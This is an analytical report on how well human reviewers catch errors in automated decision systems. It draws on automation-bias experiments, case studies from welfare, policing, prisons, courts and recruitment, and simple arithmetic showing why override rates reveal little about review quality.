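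Checking also declines when errors are rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that the ability to oversee a system "decays precisely when the system is good". An example shows why. Suppose a full check takes an officer half an hour. If one suspension in ten is wrong, he finds an error every five hours at best. If one in a hundred is wrong, he needs fifty hours to find one, so for more than a week his checks will seem to have achieved nothing.

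### The flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known early experiment. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but the other instruments were always right.

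The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and recommended the wrong response to another six.

| | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events the aid got wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(Some entries in the first two rows follow from Skitka's other figures by subtraction.)

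On average, students with the aid followed nearly two-thirds of its six wrong recommendations. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. Their average estimate of the aid's reliability was about 82%, below its actual 94% for both announcing events and recommending responses. They still followed it against instruments they knew to be accurate, so telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough.

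In the trade press, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated this as a warning about cockpits, saying the gap between the two groups should set off "alarm bells". But students who had the aid did better overall, as the last row of the table shows. The aid failed on twelve events and helped on eighty-eight. Whether an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails as well as on how people behave when it does.

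A student who did exactly what the aid recommended would have responded correctly to 88 events. Students with the aid averaged 88.67. Paying attention to the other instruments gained them less than one event in a hundred, because they caught some of the aid's mistakes but added about as many of their own.

Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. In simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had never appeared. The reasons that reviewers in welfare offices write down could be wrong in the same way. An officer could sincerely record that he had compared the payslips with the employer's reports when he had not.

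### What a risk score does to a decision

Unlike a flight instrument's reading, a risk score is a prediction, so a reviewer can't simply check it. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied such scores with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers predicted how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial and earned more for accurate predictions. Some also saw a statistical model's prediction.

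Green and Chen report that participants who saw the model's predictions were still less accurate than the model. The participants couldn't effectively judge the model's accuracy or their own. Using the predictions also led them to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this bias, because it arose when people used the predictions.

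In a second paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen extended the work to loans. Participants did not adjust their reliance on the model according to how well it performed. If reviewers behave the same way, they give a controller some benefit when its model improves but little protection when the model gets worse.

A score may also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 laypeople to act as officials. In the government-loan part of the experiment, seeing a risk score made participants more risk-averse, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. With a score of 0.81 at the top of the file, the officer may ask whether the claimant looks risky instead of whether she earned too much.

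### Rejecting good advice, and accepting it selectively

The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, where a person rejects an algorithm's advice in favour of her own judgement even when she has evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the *USS Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew disregarded the system. A benefits officer who made this mistake would restart payments to people the system had correctly flagged for hiding income.

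*Selective adherence* means following advice when it fits one's stereotypes and doubting it when it does not. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this and for automation bias in a set of Dutch experiments published in 2023 and cited by Gaudeul and colleagues (discussed below). Participants judged teachers. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, made by either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it.

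In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The 904 participants in the second didn't either, but they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, who neither followed the algorithm more than the expert nor accepted negative predictions more readily for minority teachers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because the study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm.

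The first result shows only that participants deferred to an algorithm no more than to an expert. They may have deferred too much to both. If an officer would uphold a wrongful suspension just as readily on a colleague's word, the claimant is no better off. The civil servants' even-handedness is encouraging, but nobody knows how long it lasts after news coverage of a scandal ends.

### Recruiters and bankers

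The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran the largest experiment on professionals and announced it in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to measure who was a productive worker or a reliable borrower.

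Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from twelve pairs of these applicants. One group decided without AI. Another had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The third had a "fair" AI that left both out. The professionals knew which kind they had, because the researchers told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

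*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports that the professionals followed neither AI very closely. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and as a group they earned no more with it than without.

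Reviewers followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as much as the fair one, despite the warning. Without AI advice, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men overall, although its influence was too weak to notice in any one choice. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion and not automation bias. Algorithm aversion describes the 55%, but hardly the professionals who knew that an AI discriminated and still let it influence their choices, so both problems seem to have been present. The evidence for selective adherence is weaker. The paper concludes that deciders followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own, but in its analysis, deciders' own preferences affected their choices equally with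 or without an AI.

The payment scheme also gave people some reason to accept the discrimination. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85% on the researchers' own measures), so using it could help a banker get a good return. In interviews, participants said they represented their employer's point of view and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer with that attitude could recognise a discriminatory output and still approve it.

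### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from a 2022 international survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. Participants had ten seconds or less to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

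On the easier images, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages cover all trials with AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. For the trials with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 18.2% and 8.3%, about twice as high.

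The two groups rejected correct advice at similar rates (45.1% and 44.4%). Kahn and colleagues infer that people are much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, but this may be an artefact of how they counted trials. The totals, 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, are about what we would expect if they included every easy trial with AI advice, even those where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept her answer would count as averse to the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

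The evidence for a difference in following bad advice is stronger, but the cause is uncertain. The cadets had learned about AI at the academy, but they were also better at the task. They got 77% right in the practice round, against 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing between two options. The gap in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they do not claim to have proved that training explains it. In the cadets' favour, they also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was extensively tested as when told that it was still in training, while the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

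Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment could measure who changes their mind but not whether people anchor on a number they see first, as the officer sees the 0.81.

### Are people and AI better together?

These experiments don't show how people working with an AI compare with whichever of the two does better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, examines this by statistically combining 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two. The shortfall was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations.

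The average combines gains and losses. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, as reviewers do.

An officer with the claimant's payslips can judge her wages better than the model can, but a loan officer probably cannot predict better than the model whether a borrower will repay. The synthesis therefore gives a reason to expect more from reviews that can settle a question of fact than from reviews of a prediction. It is weaker evidence about any particular office, because it averages experiments on subjects as different as medical images, fake reviews and criminal records, and the average does not describe any of them very well.

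### From volunteers to trained reviewers

*Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* argues that experiments like Green and Chen's cannot show how judges would use a risk score, because online workers lack judges' professional training and commitments and do not understand how a judge has to reason. The same objection applies to experiments on benefits decisions, because an officer who has seen fifty late payroll reports will think of that explanation at once, while a student will not.

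Expertise does not make people immune, however. The pilots were professionals. Radiologists at every level of experience have become less accurate at reading mammograms when a computer gave them a wrong recommendation. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. (That is a share of the errors. It does not mean that clinicians followed 45.5% of the wrong advice.)

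Other differences between the laboratory and the office suggest that officers would notice fewer errors than the volunteers did. Volunteers in the aircraft experiment had the evidence on the screen, while an officer may have to wait a week for a payslip. The advice in that experiment was often wrong, which gives people a reason to stay alert, whereas errors in a good profiling system are rare. Volunteers also have no backlog, and no supervisor who asks why they disagreed with the computer.

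Reviewers in an office may not get the feedback they need to improve, either. An officer who upholds a wrongful suspension usually hears no more about it unless the claimant appeals. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they could not judge their own performance or the AI's without knowing how their decisions turned out.

It seems reasonable to assume that the mechanisms in these experiments also apply to trained reviewers, but not that the percentages do. A controller that wants to know how often its own reviewers catch errors has to measure it. The effect on claimants can then be calculated the same way for every controller.

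### What happens to 1,000 suspensions

Suppose the welfare office suspends 1,000 payments, and 100 of the suspensions are wrong. A reviewer examines all of them. He reverses 40% of the wrong suspensions and 5% of the right ones, so he

- fixes 0.40 × 100 = 40 wrong suspensions;
- spoils 0.05 × 900 = 45 right ones.

The reviewer reversed 40 wrong suspensions and 45 right ones, so the number of correct results fell from 900 to 895. The office made more mistakes than it would have made without him, even though he was eight times as likely to reverse a wrong suspension as a right one.

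These rates are invented but not unrealistic. In the flight simulator, students departed from 35% of the aid's wrong recommendations and responded incorrectly to just under 6% of the events that the aid got right.

To find the break-even point, let e be the share of suspensions that are wrong, h the share of wrong suspensions that the reviewer reverses, and f the share of right suspensions that he reverses. Review increases the number of correct results if

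h × e > f × (1 − e)

or, after dividing both sides by f × e,

h / f > (1 − e) / e

When e is 0.10, the right-hand side is 9, but the reviewer's ratio is only 8. To break even, he would have to catch 45% of the wrong suspensions or overturn no more than 4.4% of the right ones.

As the system improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to correct more errors than he introduces. If only 1% of suspensions are wrong, he has to be more than 99 times as likely to reverse a wrong one as a right one. If he still catches 40% of the wrong ones, he must reverse fewer than about 0.4% of the right ones. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore reduce errors at first and add to them once the system improves.

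### When the two mistakes are not equally bad

So far a wrongful suspension and a wrongful payment have counted the same. Most people would think it worse to leave an honest claimant without rent money than to pay a dishonest one for another month. Let a wrongful suspension count k times as much as a wrongful payment. Review is then worthwhile if

k × h × e > f × (1 − e)

The reviewer removes 40 wrongful suspensions and adds 45 wrongful payments, so he does net harm if the two errors count equally. He breaks even when a wrongful suspension counts 1.125 times as much as a wrongful payment (k = 45/40). If it counts three times as much, he prevents 120 units of harm and causes 45, which makes him clearly worth having.

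Neither k nor the threshold of 0.75 can be derived from the data. It also isn't always safe to assume that k is large, because a wrongful payment leaves the claimant with a debt if the office later demands the money back.

This argument also stops applying when k is above 9. Reversing suspensions at random then does more good than harm, but reversing all 1,000 would do better still, because paying the 900 people who shouldn't be paid would do less harm than cutting off the 100 who should. An office that gives that much weight to avoiding wrongful suspensions should stop suspending people based on this score, and so doesn't need a better reviewer for these cases.

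### When only people who object get a review

When cases are reviewed only on request, the share of wrong suspensions among them may be much higher, because people who know that they have done nothing wrong are probably more likely to object. Suppose 300 in 1,000 reviewed suspensions are wrong, and the reviewer works exactly as before. He fixes 120 of the wrong ones and spoils 35 of the correct ones, so the number of correct results rises from 700 to 785. The rate at which he fixes wrong suspensions is still 8 times the rate at which he spoils correct ones, and review now increases the number of correct results as long as that ratio is above 7/3, or about 2.3.

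This doesn't show that review on request is better for claimants. Suppose the 1,000 objections come from 5,000 suspensions, of which 500 were wrong. The other 200 wrongly suspended people never objected, perhaps because they didn't understand the letter.

| | Review of all 5,000 | Review of the 1,000 who object |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions fixed | 200 | 120 |
| Right suspensions spoiled | 225 | 35 |
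| Change in correct results | −25 | +85 |
| Wrong suspensions that remain | 300 | 380 |

If all mistakes count equally, review on request does better than reviewing everybody, with a fifth of the work. But reviewing everybody prevents 80 more wrongful suspensions and results in 190 more wrongful payments. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, it is the better choice if a wrongful suspension is more than about 2.4 times (190/80) as bad as a wrongful payment.

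The calculation assumes that the reviewer's rates stay the same, and they may not. An honest claimant who objects can bring her payslips, which should make her case easier to recognise, but a dishonest one can bring a plausible story.

### Why the override rate reveals so little

Controllers can easily count overrides, and it is natural to treat the number as a measure of whether review is genuine. In the first example, the reviewer reversed 40 + 45 = 85 of 1,000 suspensions, an override rate of 8.5%. Very different reviewers could produce the same figure:

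| Reviewer | Wrong suspensions reversed, of 100 | Right suspensions reversed, of 900 | Correct results | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0% |
| Reviewer in the example | 40 | 45 | 895 | 8.5% |
| Reverses 85 at random | 8.5 on average | 76.5 on average | 832 | 8.5% |
| Reverses only wrong suspensions | 85 | 0 | 985 | 8.5% |

The reviewer who picks files to override at random and the one who almost never makes a mistake have the same override rate, although their results differ by 153 cases. The override rate is h × e + f × (1 − e), where e is the share of cases the system gets wrong, h is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides, and f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overrides. The office cannot work out all three from the override rate alone. To tell the reviewers apart, it has to find out the correct answer in a sample of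 cases, including some in which the reviewer agreed with the system.

The first row shows a problem with judging review by accuracy alone. The officer who approves everything in thirty seconds leaves more correct results than the conscientious reviewer listed below him. But he also leaves all 100 honest claimants without their money, while the conscientious reviewer leaves 60.

Even a reviewer's true catch rate can be misleading if he defers to the system more often for some groups than for others. Suppose 50 of the 100 wrongly suspended claimants were born abroad, and he reverses 60% of the wrong suspensions among people born in the country (30) and 20% among those born abroad (10). His overall rate is still 40%, but a wrongly suspended claimant born abroad is a third as likely to get her money back as one born in the country.

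## What happens when review is used in practice?

Few organisations publish anything about their reviewers' work. Those that do usually give only the share of results that staff changed, and readers cannot tell from this whether the changes were right. The figure is more informative when readers also know what the staff could see, how hard it was for them to disagree, and whether anyone later checked if the staff or the system had been correct.

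### Poland: 0.58% of profiles changed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* The profile determined what help a person could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Most people in the third got no help, because that profile excluded them from the regular programmes and job centres rarely ran the alternatives.

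The program scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from the job centre's database, and a counsellor entered the rest after an interview. The counsellor then saw the profile and could change it. Counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, according to a labour ministry report cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. But 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half knew how and had been willing to.

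Changing a profile took effort and carried some risk. The counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all changes. Counsellors who accepted the profile didn't have to justify it and saw no warning. They were also short of time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and in December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about twenty seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

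The figure of 0.58% still understates how much the counsellors decided. One question was about what made it hard for the person to find work, and none of its 22 possible answers was homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the real problem was that employers wouldn't hire someone without an address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the scoring produced. A counsellor who picks the answers to get the profile she wants has overridden the system, but the software records her as agreeing with it. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports such workarounds among counsellors who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly.

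These hidden decisions were harder to challenge than an open override. The ministry advised counsellors not to show people the list of possible answers, so nobody could point out that the counsellor had ticked the wrong one. People also could not appeal against the profile.

There seems to be no study of whether the changed profiles were better than the original ones. They may not have been, because the training materials told counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and his answers, which invites them to act on suspicion. When the government asked job centres for their opinion of the tool, 44% found it useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because parliament should have specified in a statute which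 data the tool could use. The ruling did not depend on how well the tool or its reviewers worked.

### Spain: the police and VioGén

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his current or former partner will attack her again. By January 2025 they had made more than 7.1 million assessments, covering over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). The instruction introduced a new version of the system from 30 June 2025.

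*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, describes the version in use since 2019. The interior ministry did not give Eticas access to the data. When a woman reports an assault, an officer marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which determines the police protection she gets. The officer can raise the level but not lower it.

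Sources usually report that officers leave the level unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas takes this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) also refers to a 2014 study. A decade later, officials gave about the same figure to the New York Times, in an investigation republished as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' behaviour has hardly changed or people keep repeating an old number. The 2014 study predates both the 2019 questionnaire and the 2025 system. Eticas also writes in one place that 95% of *officers* left the score unchanged, which is a different claim. The share of reviewers who make changes can be much larger than the share of decisions they change. In Poland, the share of counsellors who had changed at least one profile was 85 times the share of profiles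 they changed.

Raising a case's risk level commits the police to more work. They must reassess a low-risk case every 60 days, a high-risk case within seven days and an extreme one within 72 hours, as well as provide protection. The designers set the thresholds partly to match the number of cases at each level to the resources available. An officer at a busy station therefore has a reason to accept a low score, even if nobody would criticise him for raising it.

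The New York Times found that of 98 women in a judicial review of homicides, all previously assessed by VioGén, 55 had been scored as negligible or low risk. But these two levels also made up about 87% of active cases in 2021, based on figures in Eticas' audit. If the scores were unrelated to danger, we would expect about 85 of the 98 women to have been scored that low. The comparison is rough because the killings took place over many years and the mix of cases has changed. It suggests that the scores contain information, but that an officer who relies on a low one will still miss many of the women in greatest danger.

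It is very hard to tell whether the officers' overrides are correct. Suppose an officer raises a woman's risk level from low to high, the police guard her house and nothing happens. The protection may have worked, or the original score may have been right. To tell which, researchers would have to leave some women at high risk unprotected, and Eticas cites a study that rules out such a control group for legal, ethical and social reasons.

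An override in the wrong direction is easier to recognise afterwards. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a judgment of September 2020 in which a Spanish court held the interior ministry liable for the Guardia Civil's poor protection of a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low. The officers changed this to "not appreciated", the lowest level, without making further enquiries or having any new evidence. They probably did so under an earlier protocol, since the 2019 rules, as Eticas describes them, would not have allowed it.

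### Catalonia: prison staff and RisCanvi

Prisons in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will commit another violent crime or fail to return from leave. Professionals such as psychologists and social workers fill in up to 43 items about the prisoner and see a result of low, medium or high risk. They can change the result if they give reasons. The assessment then informs decisions about leave and parole.

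Spanish press reports in 2021 said that staff changed 3.2% of results. The percentage does not show whether they mostly raised or lowered the assessed risk, and no public study appears to have followed up the changed cases to see whether the changes were correct.

The consequences for staff are lopsided. If a psychologist lowers a prisoner's risk level and he attacks someone while on leave, her name is on the justification. If she leaves a harmless man at high risk and he stays in prison, nobody will find out she was wrong. She can protect herself by accepting high scores, even if she doubts them.

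Override rates can be high. In the EU's passenger-data scheme, where the reviewers' whole job is to check matches, they reject five in six as wrong. This figure rests on the reviewers' own verdicts, so it doesn't measure how many of the passengers they cleared should have stayed on the list.

### The Netherlands: files without reasons

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for manual review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official who reviewed the high-scoring applications received no information about why the system had selected them. One of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

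An official who knows a file was flagged because of an income mismatch can compare two figures and close it. If he knows only that the file is "high risk", he has to look for anything that might be wrong. He also can't object that nationality is a bad reason for an investigation, because he doesn't know it played a part.

Reviewers could often find a fault in a childcare benefit file, because parents had to document their costs and pay part of them themselves. The tax authority long applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid the last few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay all of it. An official could therefore review a file carefully, find a real gap in the paperwork and still ruin a family that had not committed fraud.

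The model was responsible for only part of the scandal. In some of the worst cases, human investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of its customers as a group. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the organisation, wrote that it had acted wrongly in one such case and should compensate the parents, but the organisation set her advice aside. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Better explanations would have helped officials see the discrimination, but could not have made an all-or-nothing rule fair. As Palmen's case shows, even a correct objection achieves little when the person making it lacks the authority to act on it.

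### Michigan: error rates with and without people

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. For almost two years it could find a person guilty of fraud without human involvement. It compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to people whose data did not match. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could be found guilty by default. Some people never saw the questions because the agency had posted them to an online account they no longer used. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute, on top of repayment.

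One source of mismatches closely resembles the late payroll report in the invented claimant's case. According to lawsuits against the state, MiDAS took a person's earnings for a quarter and spread them evenly over its thirteen weeks. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost his job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight. The calculation gives

$6,500 / 13 = $500 a week

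He then appears to have concealed $500 in every week for which he claimed. A person who looked at his pay dates would see the mistake at once.

Michigan's unemployment agency later re-examined its fraud findings and reported the results in 2017:

| How the agency had decided | Fraud findings re-examined | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

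This is one of very few comparisons of its kind from a real system. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the comparison does not establish that human involvement halved the error rate. Staff may have handled different kinds of claim, and "some human involvement" could mean a thorough investigation or a few clicks.

The table also counts only people whom the agency found guilty, so it leaves out everyone a member of staff had cleared. This could make the human contribution larger than it looks. Suppose staff received 100 cases as bad as the computer's, with 85 innocent people and 15 guilty ones, and confirmed all 15 guilty ones. For 44% of their fraud findings to be wrong, they must also have confirmed about 12 innocent people:

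12 / (12 + 15) = 44%

On these assumptions, the reviewers would have cleared 73 of the 85 innocent people (86%). If they received easier cases, they may have cleared hardly anyone. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities.

Even on the favourable account, 44% of the agency's fraud findings were wrong despite review, which is almost 10,000 findings. An agency that is wrong that often should not accuse people of fraud on that evidence. Michigan stopped letting the computer decide alone in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

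### Allegheny County: screeners who noticed

The best evidence that reviewers can notice a system's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, call screeners decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have also seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from the family's records. For the highest scores, the county investigates by default, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

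A technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault to study how screeners reacted to bad advice in their normal work. They recalculated what the scores should have been and compared these with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were more likely to depart from the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

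This is a counterexample to the case of the student pilots, who followed the aid even when working instruments contradicted it. The screeners had their own information, including the caller's account and the family's history, and they had made these decisions professionally before the tool existed. Overriding the tool took some effort but was a normal part of the procedure.

De-Arteaga and colleagues call a score wrong if it differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. Screeners who noticed the fault were therefore catching data errors, like the late wage report. The study does not show that they could also recognise a correctly calculated score that was misleading about a particular child.

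In a later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about black and white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9%. In interviews, workers said they assessed the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations. The effect on accuracy was less clear, so the smaller gap does not by itself prove that the workers chose the right families to investigate.

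### Judges: a few good overriders

The most careful measurements of whether overrides are right come from American courts. Many judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and they may ignore it. Researchers can observe whether a defendant misbehaves only if the judge releases him, so when a judge detains someone whose score favored release, they cannot see how that person would have behaved.

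Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang developed a method for this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). It relies on similar defendants coming before different judges more or less by chance, and on some judges releasing many more people than others. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges help to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released the defendants they detained.

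One study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Some evidence suggests that the successful judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the others overreacted to striking events. In a court with the usual mix of judges, allowing overrides would therefore reduce accuracy on average, though forbidding them would also prevent the good overrides.

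Overrides can also bring back unequal treatment. Judges in Kentucky widened a racial gap with their discretion, unlike the screeners in Allegheny County, who narrowed one. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, unless the judge gave a reason for departing from it. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override this default for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

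Reviewers sometimes deliberately give up predictive accuracy when they override a score. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that risk scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient to young defendants, who tend to score high. If reoffending were the only measure, that leniency would count as a mistake, but many people think an 18-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old for the same crime. It is therefore easier to tell whether a reviewer has judged a wage record correctly than whether she was right to override a sentencing score.

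### Recruitment in the UK: the pile that nobody reads

In spring 2026 the ICO published findings from its work with about 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes from the evidence the regulator saw that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

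The tools gave candidates a "fit" score based on written applications or skills tests, for example. Hiring managers could usually see the scores on a dashboard and were supposed to review them before choosing whom to take forward. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom. In its case study, a manager has been taught to review everyone, but she concentrates on the candidates marked green, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

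This happens because the manager doesn't have time to read every application closely. If 500 people apply and she has ten hours, spending fifteen minutes on each of the 30 green applications takes seven and a half hours and leaves about nineteen seconds for each of the other 470. The tool's ratings then determine how she spends her time, even though she never decided to trust them. If the tool wrongly marks a strong candidate red, the mistake is among the applications she barely reads. She will eventually find out that some green candidates were disappointing, but not that a red candidate she turned down would have been excellent.

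In a single recruitment round, a human may be meaningfully involved in the decision to hire one candidate but not in the decision to reject another. The rejected candidate is then legally entitled to the safeguards for automated decisions, even though the employer thinks it has made no automated decisions. The ICO tells employers either to provide those safeguards or to have someone meaningfully consider every candidate.

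These findings also cast doubt on surveys in which organisations describe their own checking, because the employers in the recruitment study would probably have said that they checked too. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government study in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. By contrast, in a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, which the ICO also cites, 37% of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals said they had automated rejections entirely.

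### Welfare and immigration systems

Recent scrutiny of public systems has focused much more on the models than on the people who review their results. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions tested a model that flags requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit, as possible fraud. Its internal analysis, released in late 2024, found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department defended the system partly by pointing out that a member of staff always makes the final decision. The analysis could not confirm that this protects people, because it did not measure how often staff catch wrongly flagged claims. Even if staff catch every error, claimants may still have to wait for their money.

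Amsterdam developed a system called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation and worked hard to remove bias from it. The city then compared the model with its caseworkers in a live pilot. The model did no better than the caseworkers and new biases appeared, so the city abandoned it, according to a June 2025 joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city could judge from this comparison whether to use the model at all, which it could not have judged from the number of overrides.

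The British Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on, and the people affected may face detention or removal. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and described in 2024 show that the tool's screen requires officials to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The Polish system had the same arrangement a decade earlier. No published audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often reviewers of a welfare or border system catch its errors.

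### How many people ask for a review?

Nobody seems to know what happens in practice. The GDPR and the UK GDPR do not require controllers to publish how many people ask for human intervention or how many decisions change as a result. There appear to be no national statistics on this for any EU country or the UK.

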